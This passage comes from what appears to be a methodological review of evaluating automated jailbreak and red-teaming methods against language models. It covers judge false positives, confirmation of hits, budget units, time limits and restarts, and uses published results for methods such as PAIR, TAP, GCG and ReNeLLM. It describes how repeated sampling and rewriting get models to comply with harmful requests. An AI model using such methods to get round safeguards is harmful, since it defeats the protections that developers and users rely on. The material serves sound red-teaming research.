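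Sampling more responses per request can greatly raise the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under both the refusal-phrase judge and the language-model judge. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under the first and 50% under the second. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the true rate at about 42%. By that estimate, the target did answer some requests when asked often enough, but more than half of the successes counted by the refusal-phrase judge were false.

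Newer models and better judges have not removed the problem. Moshood and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both released in 2026, with 1,836 altered versions of harmful requests. Three automatic classifiers voted on each response and flagged 312 cases where a model had refused the original request but complied with the altered one. Three people checked these cases and confirmed 19, or 6%. In 159 cases the alteration had removed the harmful intent, and in another 94 the model did not really comply. The rest were unclear or the annotators could not agree. The 253 clear errors are about 7% of the roughly 3,400 responses that could have been flagged, far above the 0.5% in the invented example.

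Selecting only the flagged cases concentrated the errors. In a sample of 150 altered requests from the whole set, 89% kept the original harmful intent, but only 28% of the 312 flagged cases did. An evaluator who checked only a general sample would have concluded that the inputs were mostly sound and missed that most of the flagged ones had lost the original intent.

False hits can also change which method seems best. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) searched for ways to make an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, obey instructions planted in files and emails. They distinguished findings, where an automatic detector went off, from verified attacks, where planted text led directly to a dangerous action that succeeded. One version of their method, which got extra points for setting off the detector and for other signs of progress, produced 18 findings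 but no verified attacks. Another version, with prompts aimed at particular dangerous actions, produced fewer findings, 13, but one was a verified attack. Each version was run only once, so these results are weak evidence about which is better, but they do show how a search can collect points without finding what the tester wants.

### Confirming a hit

The remedy is to treat each hit as provisional:

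1. When the judge reports a failure, pause the run and save the input, the response and the state of the search.
2. Have a second judge or a person assess the saved response. Whoever checks it should see the original test goal, in case the input has drifted away from it, but should not know which method produced it.
3. Send the same input to the target several more times and record how often it fails again.
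4. If the hit is confirmed, end the run. If not, resume the search from the saved state.
5. Charge the time and target calls spent on checking to the method's budget.

The second judge adds little unless it makes different mistakes from the first. If it wrongly accepts one in ten of the first judge's false hits, the chance that sampling reports a false success on a target that never fails drops from 78% to 14%. Moshood and colleagues had three classifiers vote, and human reviewers still rejected most of the hits. A person is therefore the better second judge where the budget allows.

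An alternative is to measure the judge's error rate in advance. Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a new attack check about 100 examples by hand. This would reveal a judge that is badly wrong about a particular method, but it could easily miss a small error rate that repeated attempts magnify. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of responses has a 61% chance of making no mistakes in 100. Researchers would need to check about 600 responses and find no mistakes to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.5%. Checking the hits is a better use of effort because all the false positives are among them.

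Automatic checking takes little time. On a target that never fails, sampling would produce an average of 1.5 false hits in 300 calls. Replaying each hit five times, at two seconds per call, would take 15 of the 600 seconds. Human checking takes longer. With the 159 goals that Hughes and colleagues used and ten runs on each, sampling could produce about 2,400 false hits. A person would need 80 hours to check them at two minutes each.

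A person's time is also hard to fit into a 600-second limit, especially if hits arrive overnight. One solution is to stop the clock during the check and then deduct a fixed amount, such as 30 seconds, for every hit from any method. On a target that never fails, sampling would lose about 45 seconds per run and rewriting about 9. This counts the judge's mistakes against the method, which seems fair because anyone using the method in practice would have to sort through the same false hits.

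Confirmation can't recover the failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses half of them, the share of sampling runs that succeed within 600 seconds falls from 95% to 78%, and the share of rewriting runs falls from 84% to 60%. To detect missed failures, someone has to read a random sample of the responses that the judge passed, separately for each method.

### Whether replay is fair to rare failures

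A real failure may be rare, so accepting a hit only if the input works again on most replays can exclude real failures. The successful inputs that Hughes and colleagues found worked again only about 20% of the time. Software testers usually want a bug that they can reproduce, and a target that fails every time is easier to study, but a hit doesn't have to meet that standard to be real.

Replaying an input under the same judge removes one-off errors but not systematic ones. Moshood and colleagues sent each of their 312 flagged inputs to the models four more times, and the classifiers again labelled about 80% of the responses as compliant, even though most of these inputs had failed the human check. The classifiers kept making the same mistake because the models kept giving the same kind of response.

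These two figures come from different models and judges, but together they show how a strict threshold could reject nearly all the real failures and keep nearly all the false ones. If a hit had to succeed in at least three of five replays, a real failure that works 20% of the time would pass 6% of the time, while a false hit that the judge accepts 80% of the time would pass 94% of the time. Requiring only one success in five would still reject a third of such real failures.

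A threshold also favours some methods over others. Repeated sampling tends to find inputs that work occasionally, while a method that refines one input may produce something more reliable. A threshold is reasonable when the purpose of the test is to find out whether an attacker could exploit the target at will, provided that the evaluator sets it before the runs begin. But if the purpose is to find out whether an agent can ever be made to send a phishing link to a colleague, one confirmed case is enough, even if the next twenty attempts fail. The check of the saved response should then decide whether the hit counts, and the evaluator can report the replay rate separately.

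## Choosing what to cap: time, target calls, computation or money

Once the methods share the same goals, judge and starting inputs, the evaluator must also give them the same budget, and the unit of that budget can decide which method wins. In the invented example, when each method has 600 seconds per goal, sampling succeeds in 95% of runs and rewriting in 84%. When each has 60 target calls instead, sampling succeeds in only 45%, while rewriting stays at 84% because 60 calls is what it makes in 600 seconds. Both comparisons are correct, and they differ because rewriting produces better inputs but takes longer to produce each one.

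### When a better input is worth the wait

With c seconds per call and a chance p of success on each, the average time to the first success is c/p, or 200 seconds for sampling and 333 for rewriting. Writing r for rewriting and s for sampling, rewriting is faster on average only if cᵣ/pᵣ < cₛ/pₛ, which is the same as

pᵣ / pₛ > cᵣ / cₛ.

Under an equal time limit, a slower method does better only if it raises the success rate per call by a larger factor than it raises the time per call. Rewriting succeeds three times as often per call as the faster method but takes five times as long, so it finds fewer successes in the same time. It would find more if each call took less than 6 seconds or if its success rate per call were above 5%.

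The same comparison holds under a time limit. The chance of success within T seconds is 1 − (1 − p)^(T/c), which for small p is close to 1 − e^(−pT/c). The method with the larger p/c is therefore more likely to succeed at practically any limit, as long as p stays constant.

The rule also works for other budgets if c is the amount of the capped resource that each call uses. When the cap is on target calls, c is 1 for every method, so the method with the higher success rate per call does better. When the cap is on money, suppose a target call costs one cent and the attacker model adds another cent to each rewriting call. Rewriting then costs twice as much per call but is three times as likely to succeed, so it does better. A budget of $1.20 buys 120 sampling calls, with a 70% chance of at least one success, or 60 rewriting calls, with an 84% chance.

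Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, work out a similar break-even point for ordinary software. A random test takes one unit of time, and a systematic test takes c units because the method must analyse the program first. They divide a program's possible inputs into regions, and within a region either every input reveals the same error or none does. The systematic method tests each region exactly once, while random testing can test the same region again and does so more often as fewer untested regions remain.

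The aim is to test regions that together contain a share x of all inputs. If there are k regions of equal size and k is large, random testing needs about −k ln(1 − x) tests. The systematic method needs xk tests at a cost of c each, so it is faster only if

c < −ln(1 − x) / x.

The limit on c is about 2.0 for x = 80%, 2.6 for 90% and 4.7 for 99%. For regions of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an upper bound of 1/(ex(1 − x)), where e is about 2.718. At 90% this is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. In their simulations, the systematic method sometimes had to be considerably faster than that. Even a method that never repeats itself can lose to random testing if its tests take a few times as long.

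These figures don't carry over directly to red teaming. Böhme and Paul assume that an input always gives the same result, and they don't cover searches for a single failing input, which are what first-success stopping measures. Their break-even point also changes during the search. In one of their examples, with 1,000 regions, 15 errors and c = 2, random testing has found about eight errors after 800 units of time, and systematic testing about six. Both have found about 12 after 1,600 units, and from then on systematic testing is ahead.

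This suggested a hybrid that starts with random tests and switches to systematic testing when that is expected to discover more per unit of time. In the simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or outperformed both. A red-teaming equivalent might sample first to deal with the easy goals quickly, then use rewriting only for the goals that remain.

### Wall-clock time

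The main argument for a time limit is that it caps how long a tester has to wait. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that ran 674 attacks, with 7,727 trials, in about three hours. A developer who must test a model before releasing it the next morning cares about the number of trials only because it affects how long the run takes.

A time limit also includes a method's own overhead. Woodward, Brownlee and Johnson make this point in *Evals is not enough* about genetic improvement, which searches for better versions of existing software by editing its code. One method may swap lines at random, which takes almost no time, while another first collects detailed information about how the program runs. Counting only the programs tested leaves out this difference. In red teaming, the equivalent count would leave out the time that an attacker model spends writing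 prompts.

Lian (2025), in *Time-Fair Benchmarking for Metaheuristics*, turns the argument into a protocol for general-purpose search methods, such as evolutionary algorithms:

1. Set one time limit, T, for every method on a given problem.
2. Start the clock and run a method with a new random seed until it finishes or reaches its target.
3. Record its best result so far throughout the run, and when it reached the target.
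4. If time remains, start the method again with another seed. Any method may restart, stop early or use several processors, provided that its total time stays within T.
5. When the time is up, take the best result from all the restarts.
6. Do the same for the other methods, then plot their results against time.

Researchers should also report the hardware, the software versions, the average number of restarts and the time they spent on tuning.

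Lian illustrates the effect of restarts with invented numbers. A sophisticated optimiser takes 50 seconds per run and a plain one takes 10. When both evaluate the same number of candidates, the sophisticated one gets the better score. But in 50 seconds the plain one can run five times, and the best of its five results beats the sophisticated one's single result. The example shows that the ranking can reverse, but not how often that happens.

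Restarts matter in red teaming because some methods can stop before the time limit. The rewriting method of Chao and colleagues stops after at most 90 target calls. If it reached that point after 300 of its 600 seconds and the evaluator recorded a failure, half of its time would go unused. Under Lian's protocol, it would instead restart with a new seed, and its time to first success would be counted from the start of the first attempt.

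The evaluator also has to enforce the limit. Lian's pseudocode checks the clock only between restarts, so the last restart could run past T. Such overruns can be large. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares tools that automatically choose and tune machine-learning models, each with a nominal limit of 60 seconds. The median time was 62 seconds for AutoGluon and 70 for FLAML, but 120 for ORCETRA, which exceeded the limit on 78% of datasets. An evaluator can avoid this by stopping each run from outside the search program and ignoring any success after the limit.

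### What the clock also measures

A method's measured time depends partly on factors unrelated to how well it searches. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) lists the hardware, the programming language and how busy the processor is. Woodward and colleagues add that one method may be faster than another on one machine and slower on a different one, so researchers could choose a machine that favors their own method. In red teaming, delays on a company's servers also affect the measured time.

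Jiang, Zhu and Khurshid (2026) rejected a time limit in *OBsmith*. Their tool uses language models to test JavaScript obfuscators, which make code hard to read without changing what it does. They compared it with five conventional fuzzers and allowed each technique 3,000 test programs. The models' response times varied widely between runs and prompts, and became even less predictable when the models reasoned before answering. The researchers argued that results under a time limit would reflect the speed of the model and its servers as well as the quality of the tests.

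OBsmith found 11 bugs, and the five fuzzers together found three of those. But capping the number of programs removes the fuzzers' main advantage, their speed in making and running programs. The result is good evidence that OBsmith's programs were better tests, though it doesn't show which technique would find more bugs in the same amount of time.

In the invented example, a slower target can reverse the ranking without any change to either method. Suppose that the target takes 2 seconds to reply to either method, and that the other 8 seconds of each rewriting call go to the attacker model. If the target's servers become busy and replies take 4 seconds, a sampling call takes 4 seconds and a rewriting call takes 12. Each rewriting call then takes three times as long as a sampling call and is three times as likely to succeed, so the methods tie at a 78% success rate within 600 seconds. If replies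 take 6 seconds, rewriting leads by 72% to 63% within the same limit.

An evaluator who runs all the sampling on a quiet night and all the rewriting on a busy morning could therefore mistake a difference in server load for a difference between the methods. Alternating the methods from run to run exposes them to similar conditions. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to divide each running time by the time a standard program takes on a comparable problem. In red teaming, the evaluator could time a fixed, harmless request at regular intervals and use those times to correct for slow periods.

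### Parallel workers

A worker is a process that makes one call at a time. Sampling can use as many workers as the evaluator can run, because no call depends on another. A single rewriting conversation can't be split among workers, but several conversations can run at once. The table shows the effect of ten workers in the invented example, assuming they start their calls together and the run has no time limit.

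| Method | Workers | Mean seconds to first success | Mean target calls used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Sampling | 10 | 21 | 105 |
| Rewriting | 1 | 333 | 33 |
| Rewriting | 10 | 38 | 38 |

Ten workers cut the time by about 90% but slightly increase the number of calls, because when one worker succeeds, the other nine have already sent their calls. If only sampling had ten workers, it would appear 16 times as fast as rewriting instead of less than twice as fast. The figures for rewriting are also optimistic, because a method that learns from earlier replies may benefit less from them when it divides its calls among ten short conversations.

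The time limit also has to suit the number of workers. With ten workers each, sampling could make 3,000 calls in 600 seconds and rewriting could make 600. Both would succeed on almost every run, so the comparison would no longer show a difference in success rate. Cutting the limit to 60 seconds would roughly restore the original figures.

Adding workers doesn't always increase the number of calls, because many providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute. If the limit is 30, one sampling worker uses all of it, and adding nine more doesn't make sampling any faster. Rewriting makes only 6 calls a minute per worker, so it can use five workers before it reaches the limit. It would then take an average of 71 seconds to succeed, compared with 200 for sampling. When target calls are the scarce resource, as they are under this limit, the method with the higher success rate per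 call also succeeds sooner on average.

Workers sharing a machine may also slow each other down. In *Winning by Peeking*, four processes shared a computer with 20 processor cores, and every model fit was set to use all 20. FLAML and AutoGluon kept to roughly the same time but completed fewer trials, whereas ORCETRA completed its trials but took longer. Evaluators therefore need to fix the number of workers and the hardware as well as the time, and ensure that methods running simultaneously do not slow each other down.

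### Target calls

Capping target calls avoids most of these problems. Every black-box method, which sees only the target's replies, has to call the target. Anyone can count the calls, and the number doesn't depend on the hardware. Attackers also face limits on calls, since a provider can restrict how many requests an account sends and may notice a long series of suspicious ones.

Researchers who compare numerical optimisers usually count evaluations, the equivalent of target calls. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) defend this choice for their benchmarking platform of the same name because processor time depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine, which are difficult to control. If a method's own calculations take most of the time in practice, users can usually adjust the counts afterwards, provided they have a record of how long the calculations took.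 They can usually also adjust for the speed-up from parallel workers.

The evaluator still has to define a call. Woodward and colleagues note that researchers in their field could count whole programs, individual test cases or the steps inside a program, and that a method might win on one count and lose on another. In red teaming, a three-turn conversation counts as three target calls, and requesting 50 responses to one prompt counts as 50. Calls made only to score candidate inputs also count.

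The disadvantage of capping target calls is that the work a method does between calls isn't counted. Ambrosini (2026), in *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm*, found a case where this determined the ranking. He compared optimisers that design an office with low energy use, little overheating and good daylight. RBFMOpt, which uses a mathematical model of the results so far to choose the next design, was ahead of all the evolutionary and swarm methods after 500 evaluations. But those evaluations took 2.7 minutes, in which a rival could complete about 3,200, and the best rivals passed RBFMOpt's score in less than a minute.

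RBFMOpt also slowed down as its model grew. In a run of 2,000 evaluations, the time per evaluation rose from 0.4 to 9.4 seconds, and the run took 2 hours and 16 minutes. One competing method exceeded RBFMOpt's final score after a minute. This longer comparison is based on a single run, and Ambrosini developed the software that contains the fastest competing methods, but neither fact easily explains such a large gap.

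The reversal happened because the evaluations were fast. Ambrosini used a quick approximation of the building simulator, whereas the original simulator takes about 7 minutes per design. At that speed, 500 evaluations would take 58 hours with any method, RBFMOpt's extra calculations would hardly matter, and it would probably win on time as well. The slow target in the invented example has the same effect. Lian also accepts that a cap on evaluations may remain appropriate when evaluations use most of the resources.

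*Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (Peng, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite reversal when the comparison changed from equal time to equal inputs. The study tested 197 keyboard-driven programs that run in a text window. One method sent random input, and another asked a language model to choose each action. Each run had a 600-second limit. The table gives the results for genuine crashes.

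| Measure | Random input | Model-guided input |
|---|---|---|
| Median inputs per run | 253 | 12 |
| Runs that found a crash in 600 seconds | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| Runs that found a crash in the first 12 inputs | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Crashes per 1,000 inputs | 0.19 | 2.41 |

Random input won on time because it was much faster, but the model won when both had the same number of inputs. The last row exaggerates the model's advantage by making it look 13 times as efficient. Most of the crashes were easy to reach, with a median of five inputs, so random input kept adding to its input count long after it had found the easy ones. At 12 inputs each, the model's lead was less than twofold. A comparison at equal numbers of calls is therefore safer than an average over runs of very different lengths.

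The methods also found different faults. Fifteen of the programs crashed only under model-guided methods, and another ten crashed only under random input. Some of the 15 required the tester to fill in a form or log in. Peng and colleagues recommend combining the methods, first using the model to reach parts of the program and then using random input to test those parts quickly. This is similar to Böhme and Paul's hybrid, but in the reverse order.

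### Computation

Target calls can differ greatly in size, and some methods do most of their computation outside those calls. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures an attack's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The idea comes from computer security, where experts ask how much work it takes to break a system as well as whether anyone can. The number of operations doesn't depend on the chip or on how many requests it processes together.

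They estimate the operations needed to process text as

C ≈ 2NL,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens, the short pieces into which it divides text. A model with 8 billion parameters thus needs about 4 trillion operations for 250 tokens. Calculating gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the output, costs about twice as much again.

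The researchers compared three methods with up to ten steps each. A template method randomly picks one of eight fixed ways to alter the request, so each step uses only the target and the judge. A rewriting method based on Chao and colleagues' work adds an attacker model. GCG adjusts a string of characters, and for each new input it calculates gradients and runs the target on 128 candidate versions. A cap of ten steps therefore allows GCG far more computation than the other methods.

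They then plotted the share of successful runs against the average computation used. The table gives some of their results on 200 goals, with ten random seeds. Each cell shows the success rate after ten steps, followed by the computation, in trillions of operations, needed to reach a 50% success rate.

| Target | Templates | Rewriting | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 100%; 9.2 | 100%; 11.2 | 100%; 59.3 |
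| Tulu 3, after preference training | 67%; 40.9 | 75%; 79.9 | 52%; 521.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94%; 22.8 | 97%; 38.9 | 73%; 399.7 |

On the first target, all three methods succeed every time, but GCG needs 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to reach a 50% success rate. On the second, rewriting has the higher success rate after ten steps, but the templates reach 50% with about half the computation. The templates may not keep this advantage with a larger budget, because there are only eight of them and the method may run out of useful variations.

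Computation is less suitable for comparing targets of different sizes. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the study, the computation GCG needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the increase reflects the extra computation needed to run it. The larger model was also more resistant to GCG, whose success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. For the templates, the success rate fell only from 99% to 94%, while the computation rose 2.8-fold.

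At least one comparison of attacks has also used computation in place of a time limit. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, included BEAST, which normally stops after one minute. They judged that this made its results incomparable with those of the other methods, so they gave it a different stopping rule and reported total operations for every method. PRS did best on both success rate and computation, so the choice between those two measures did not affect which method won.

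The main difficulty is that developers of closed models usually don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't calculate N. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only open models with up to 8 billion parameters and list closed frontier models as future work. They also acknowledge that counting operations leaves out delays and how easily work can run in parallel. They argue that rankings by computation carry over to time and money, because each is the number of operations multiplied by some factor. This holds only if the factor is the same for every method. GCG can test its 128 candidates together on one chip, whereas a rewriting method has to wait for each reply before it writes the next input.

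### Tokens and money

Tokens are a practical substitute when the number of parameters is unknown, since providers report and charge for them. Counting them also reveals differences that a time limit hides. In the 600-second runs of Peng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 used about 150,000 tokens per run and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 24,000. But a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, so a single total for the attacker, target and judge is a poor measure of computation.

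Money puts time, target calls and computation on one scale, and it is often what a small team runs out of first. But prices change and differ between customers, so a ranking by cost can become outdated even if the methods don't change. Readers can redo the calculation if researchers report the tokens for each model separately, with the prices and the date.

### Matching the cap to the purpose

No unit is best for every comparison. The sensible choice is to cap whatever is scarce for the person who will use the result.

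| What the user wants to know | What to cap |
|---|---|
| Which method to run overnight before a release | Wall-clock time, with the hardware and workers that the user actually has |
| Which method is most dangerous to a service that limits requests | Target calls |
| How much work it takes to break an open model | Computation |
| Which method a team with a fixed budget should use | Money, at current prices |
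| Whether a new way of choosing inputs beats random choice | Target calls, followed by time to see whether the gain is worth the overhead |

The evaluator should still record the other resources, including any training and tuning before the runs. *GreyZone* (2026) does some of this. It compares four automated red-teaming services over 552 runs and records execution time and tokens alongside success. It also states that timing starts after the test environment has been reset and stops before the evidence is collected. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues recommend reporting both time and evaluations, and separating the time a method spends on its own calculations from the time its evaluations take. For red teaming, this means logging when each target call begins and ends, and how many tokens each model uses.

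With such a log, an evaluator can plot success curves in several units from one set of runs, but only within the range those runs cover. In the invented example, 600-second runs allow a comparison at up to 60 calls, because rewriting makes at most 60 calls in that time. To compare the methods at 100 calls as well, the evaluator can let each run continue until it has succeeded or reached both limits. Rewriting would need 1,000 seconds to make 100 calls, but under first-success stopping, only the 16% of its runs that had not succeeded by 600 seconds would need the extra time.

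## Choosing how long to run

After choosing what to cap, the evaluator has to set the limit, which can determine which method wins. The limit makes little difference in the invented example because each method's chance of success per call is constant. But real methods may start fast and then get stuck, or start slowly and improve. Their success curves can then cross, so the winner depends on whether the limit falls before or after the crossing.

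### Crossing curves and restarts

Hoos and Stützle (1998), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, show this with two randomized algorithms, LVA 1 and LVA 2, on the same problem. For each number of search steps, they plotted the share of runs that had found a solution. LVA 1 led early, but its success rate levelled off at about 9%. LVA 2 started more slowly but kept improving. The curves crossed at about 120 steps, so LVA 1 would have won with a limit of 60 steps and LVA 2 with a limit of 1,000.

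Restarting LVA 1 every 57 steps changes the result again, making it about 24% faster than LVA 2. A run of LVA 1 that has not succeeded after about 57 steps probably never will, so it is better to start again. Each 57-step attempt succeeds only about 5% of the time, but thirteen attempts fit into 744 steps, and half of all runs with restarts succeed within that limit.

Restarts don't always change which algorithm is better for long runs. In another of Hoos and Stützle's examples, the curves crossed at about 420 steps. Restarting the faster starter every 170 steps kept it ahead only until about 500 steps, so they suggest running it with restarts up to that point and then switching to the other algorithm.

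Whether restarts help depends on how the chance of success per call changes during a run. If it stays constant, ten attempts of six calls are exactly as good as one attempt of 60. If it falls, restarts help, and if it rises, they hurt because they discard the information the method has gathered.

Suppose in the invented example that rewriting has a 3% chance of success on each of its first ten calls and then gets stuck on an idea that cannot work. One conversation of 60 calls would succeed in only 26% of runs, but restarting every ten calls, for six conversations in total, would raise that to 84%. Sampling succeeds in 45% of runs with 60 calls, so rewriting does better than sampling only if it restarts. The method of Chao and colleagues, which runs many short conversations, already does something like restarting.

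Hansen and colleagues treat the rule for ending an attempt as part of the algorithm, which seems right for automated red-teaming too. A method's designers should choose when it restarts, using goals that are not in the comparison.

A success curve can flatten even when restarts would not help. Hoos and Stützle averaged one algorithm's results over 100 logic problems, and judging by the combined curve, restarting after about 750 steps would have helped. But on the individual problems, the chance of success stayed roughly constant throughout the search, so restarts would have made no difference. The combined curve flattened because the easy problems were solved first. An ASR curve can flatten for the same reason, when only the hard goals are left. Repeated runs on single goals can show whether the searches are getting stuck.

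### Eleven methods with up to 100 calls each

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, measured how much the limit matters in red teaming. They gave each of 11 methods up to 100 target calls per goal and stopped each run at its first success. Three methods send a fixed set of five or eight handwritten templates, one is the random sampling of Hughes and colleagues, and seven use an attacker model. Every response from the target counted towards the limit, including refusals and those collected during a method's warm-up.

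The goals were 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, two public test sets. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or 2025. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, was the judge for every method.

On the smaller Llama model and the HarmBench goals, TAP, which grows and prunes a tree of rewritten requests, led random sampling by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, a difference of 34 goals. After 100 calls, sampling led by 96.0% to 91.5%, a difference of 9 goals.

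The table shows how five of the methods progressed on JailbreakBench. Each figure is the ASR in per cent, averaged over the five targets. PAIR is Chao and colleagues' rewriting method, here run as one long conversation. ReNeLLM also rewrites requests, but a filter checks each rewrite before the target sees it.

| Method | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
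| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| Random sampling | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 65.4 | 77.2 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 47.8 | 54.4 |

ReNeLLM was ahead at every limit, but the order of the methods below it depended on the limit chosen. Among the eight methods that did not rely on fixed templates, PAIR was last after one call, third after five and sixth after 100.

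Simple methods did well. On HarmBench, random sampling reached an average of 81.3% with 100 calls, more than any method with an attacker model except ReNeLLM. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates, reached 90.7% with at most eight calls. Fixed templates are not reliably good, though, since another set of eight reached 24.1%. The budget also does not include the work of writing the templates.

These results may not hold for newer targets. He and colleagues also tested some of the methods on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a limit of 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge. Random sampling averaged 7.0%, against 35.0% for TAP, 35.3% for ReNeLLM and about 18% for CodeAttack's templates. The change of judge makes it hard to compare these figures with the earlier ones. Given more than 20 calls, sampling might have caught up, as it did on the older targets, but the experiment did not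 test this.

The methods that needed few target calls often needed many calls to the attacker model. The next table covers JailbreakBench goals on the smaller Llama model. It gives the smallest budget of target calls at which each method reached a given ASR, followed by the average number of attacker-model calls the method had made by then.

| Method | To reach 60% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 target, 17.5 attacker | 4 target, 30.3 attacker |
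| TAP | 8 target, 16.6 attacker | 89 target, 58.5 attacker |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 target, 7.5 attacker | 82 target, 20.0 attacker |
| PAIR | 13 target, 7.1 attacker | not reached |

ReNeLLM makes so many attacker calls because it may rewrite a request repeatedly before a version passes its filter. The count excludes calls to the filter. To reach 90%, Rainbow Teaming used a third fewer attacker calls than ReNeLLM but needed a budget of target calls about 20 times as large. The better choice between them depends on which kind of call is scarce. No method with an attacker model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every level.

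To test how much the results depended on the choice of goals, He et al. redrew the curves 2,000 times, each time with a new random sample of the HarmBench goals. The curves kept their broad shapes on both targets they checked, but some methods' margins of error overlapped at some budgets. This check does not account for random variation between runs or mistakes by the judge, which matter most at the longest running times.

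### A reversal with more than one cause

Nguyen and colleagues produced an even larger reversal by changing the protocol of a comparison. They tested two methods on 50 harmful requests against Vicuna-7B, an early open model. The rewriting method ran five separate searches per request, each with up to five rounds, while DeepInception, a fixed template, received a single response. Rewriting led 64% to 32%.

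They then allowed each method at most five responses per request. They sent DeepInception's template to the target five times and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds. Under this limit, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%, whereas rewriting had previously led by 32 points.

We cannot attribute the whole 82-point swing to the number of responses. Cutting rewriting from 25 responses to five also cut its starting points from five to one, and since each revision depends on earlier results, it may have explored quite different inputs. Nguyen and colleagues say that the experiment cannot separate these effects and does not show that either method is better in general. They did not repeat it, so they do not claim that another run would give the same gap. Giving each method five responses also did not equalise computation, because rewriting needs further calls to revise its inputs and check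 for refusals.

A rough calculation suggests that the separate searches, which work like restarts, were important. If five independent searches each had a 16% chance of success on every request, at least one would succeed on 58% of requests (1 − 0.84⁵), which is not far from the 64% in the original comparison. With only 50 requests, the agreement could be partly luck.

*Fair ASR* does not cover multi-turn attacks. *MT-JailBench* (2026) tested such methods with up to 50 exchanges and with up to ten, and found that some depended on the larger budget far more than others. The smaller budget also ruled out restarts, so the results again mix the effects of fewer calls and fewer restarts. An evaluator can isolate the effect of the limit by keeping the restart rule the same and taking both results from the same runs.

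### Setting the limit

Researchers have often chosen limits without giving a reason. In the fuzzing papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed, most limits ranged from an hour to several weeks, and most papers did not justify them. Several recent papers that used one particular set of test programs all ran for five hours, possibly because the paper that introduced the programs had done so. An evaluator can do better with the following procedure:

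1. Work out how long the eventual user would search, and make that the main limit.
2. Run a pilot on a few goals that will not be in the comparison, with a limit several times longer.
3. If a slow method is still gaining on the others at the main limit, plan to run well beyond it.
4. Write down the main limit before the real runs start.
5. Run to the longest limit the budget allows, and publish the whole success curve with the main limit marked on it.

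For a release check, the main limit depends on the time available. An eight-hour night has 28,800 seconds, so a developer who tests 48 goals one after another can spend 600 seconds on each. The comparison should use the same limit of 600 seconds per goal, even though its repeated runs will take much longer than one night in total.

When the concern is an attacker, the limit should reflect how many calls that attacker could plausibly make. It also has to be long enough to reveal failures that are rare but still matter. If a target fails on a share p of calls, independently each time, the number of calls needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

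n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A search needs about 300 calls to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that happens once in 100 calls, and about 3,000 for one that happens once in 1,000. With a limit of 100 calls, it would miss the rarer failure about 90% of the time, and the result would look much the same as for a target that never fails.

The pilot should be long because a slow method can find little or nothing in a short run. Klees and colleagues describe a program on which the fuzzer AFL typically found no crashes in the first 13 hours, then 40 in the next seven. Another fuzzer, Skyfire, took several days to show a clear advantage over AFL. An evaluator also cannot extrapolate from a one-hour run, since Paaßen and colleagues found no uniform trend in their rankings as they raised the limit from one hour to 24. One version of AFL improved its average rank steadily, while others rose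 or fell slightly.

Hansen and colleagues recommend repeating an experiment with larger and larger budgets, which is a practical way to run a pilot when the necessary run length is unknown. They also encourage restarting methods that stop early, so that these methods can use a large budget. They find that these restarts generally do not change how a method compares with others, because the extra successes come later in the run.

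Under first-success stopping, a longer limit adds less running time than it seems to, because only unsuccessful runs reach the limit. In the invented example, doubling the limit from 600 to 1,200 seconds raises the average length of a sampling run from 190 seconds to 200, and of a rewriting run from 280 to 325. If the target never fails on a goal, however, every run takes the full time, so doubling the limit doubles the running time.

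If the budget cannot cover both long runs and many runs, the evaluator should probably lengthen the runs first and then add more runs. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) lets readers compare different ways to divide the same total time, using a count of how many of 51 pairs of fuzzers could be reliably ranked from the data.

| Total time per fuzzer and program | Division of the time | Pairs ranked |
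|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | 20 runs of 6 hours | 33% |
| 120 hours | 10 runs of 12 hours | 49% |
| 115 hours | 5 runs of 23 hours | 55% |
| 240 hours | 20 runs of 12 hours | 65% |
| 230 hours | 10 runs of 23 hours | 55% |

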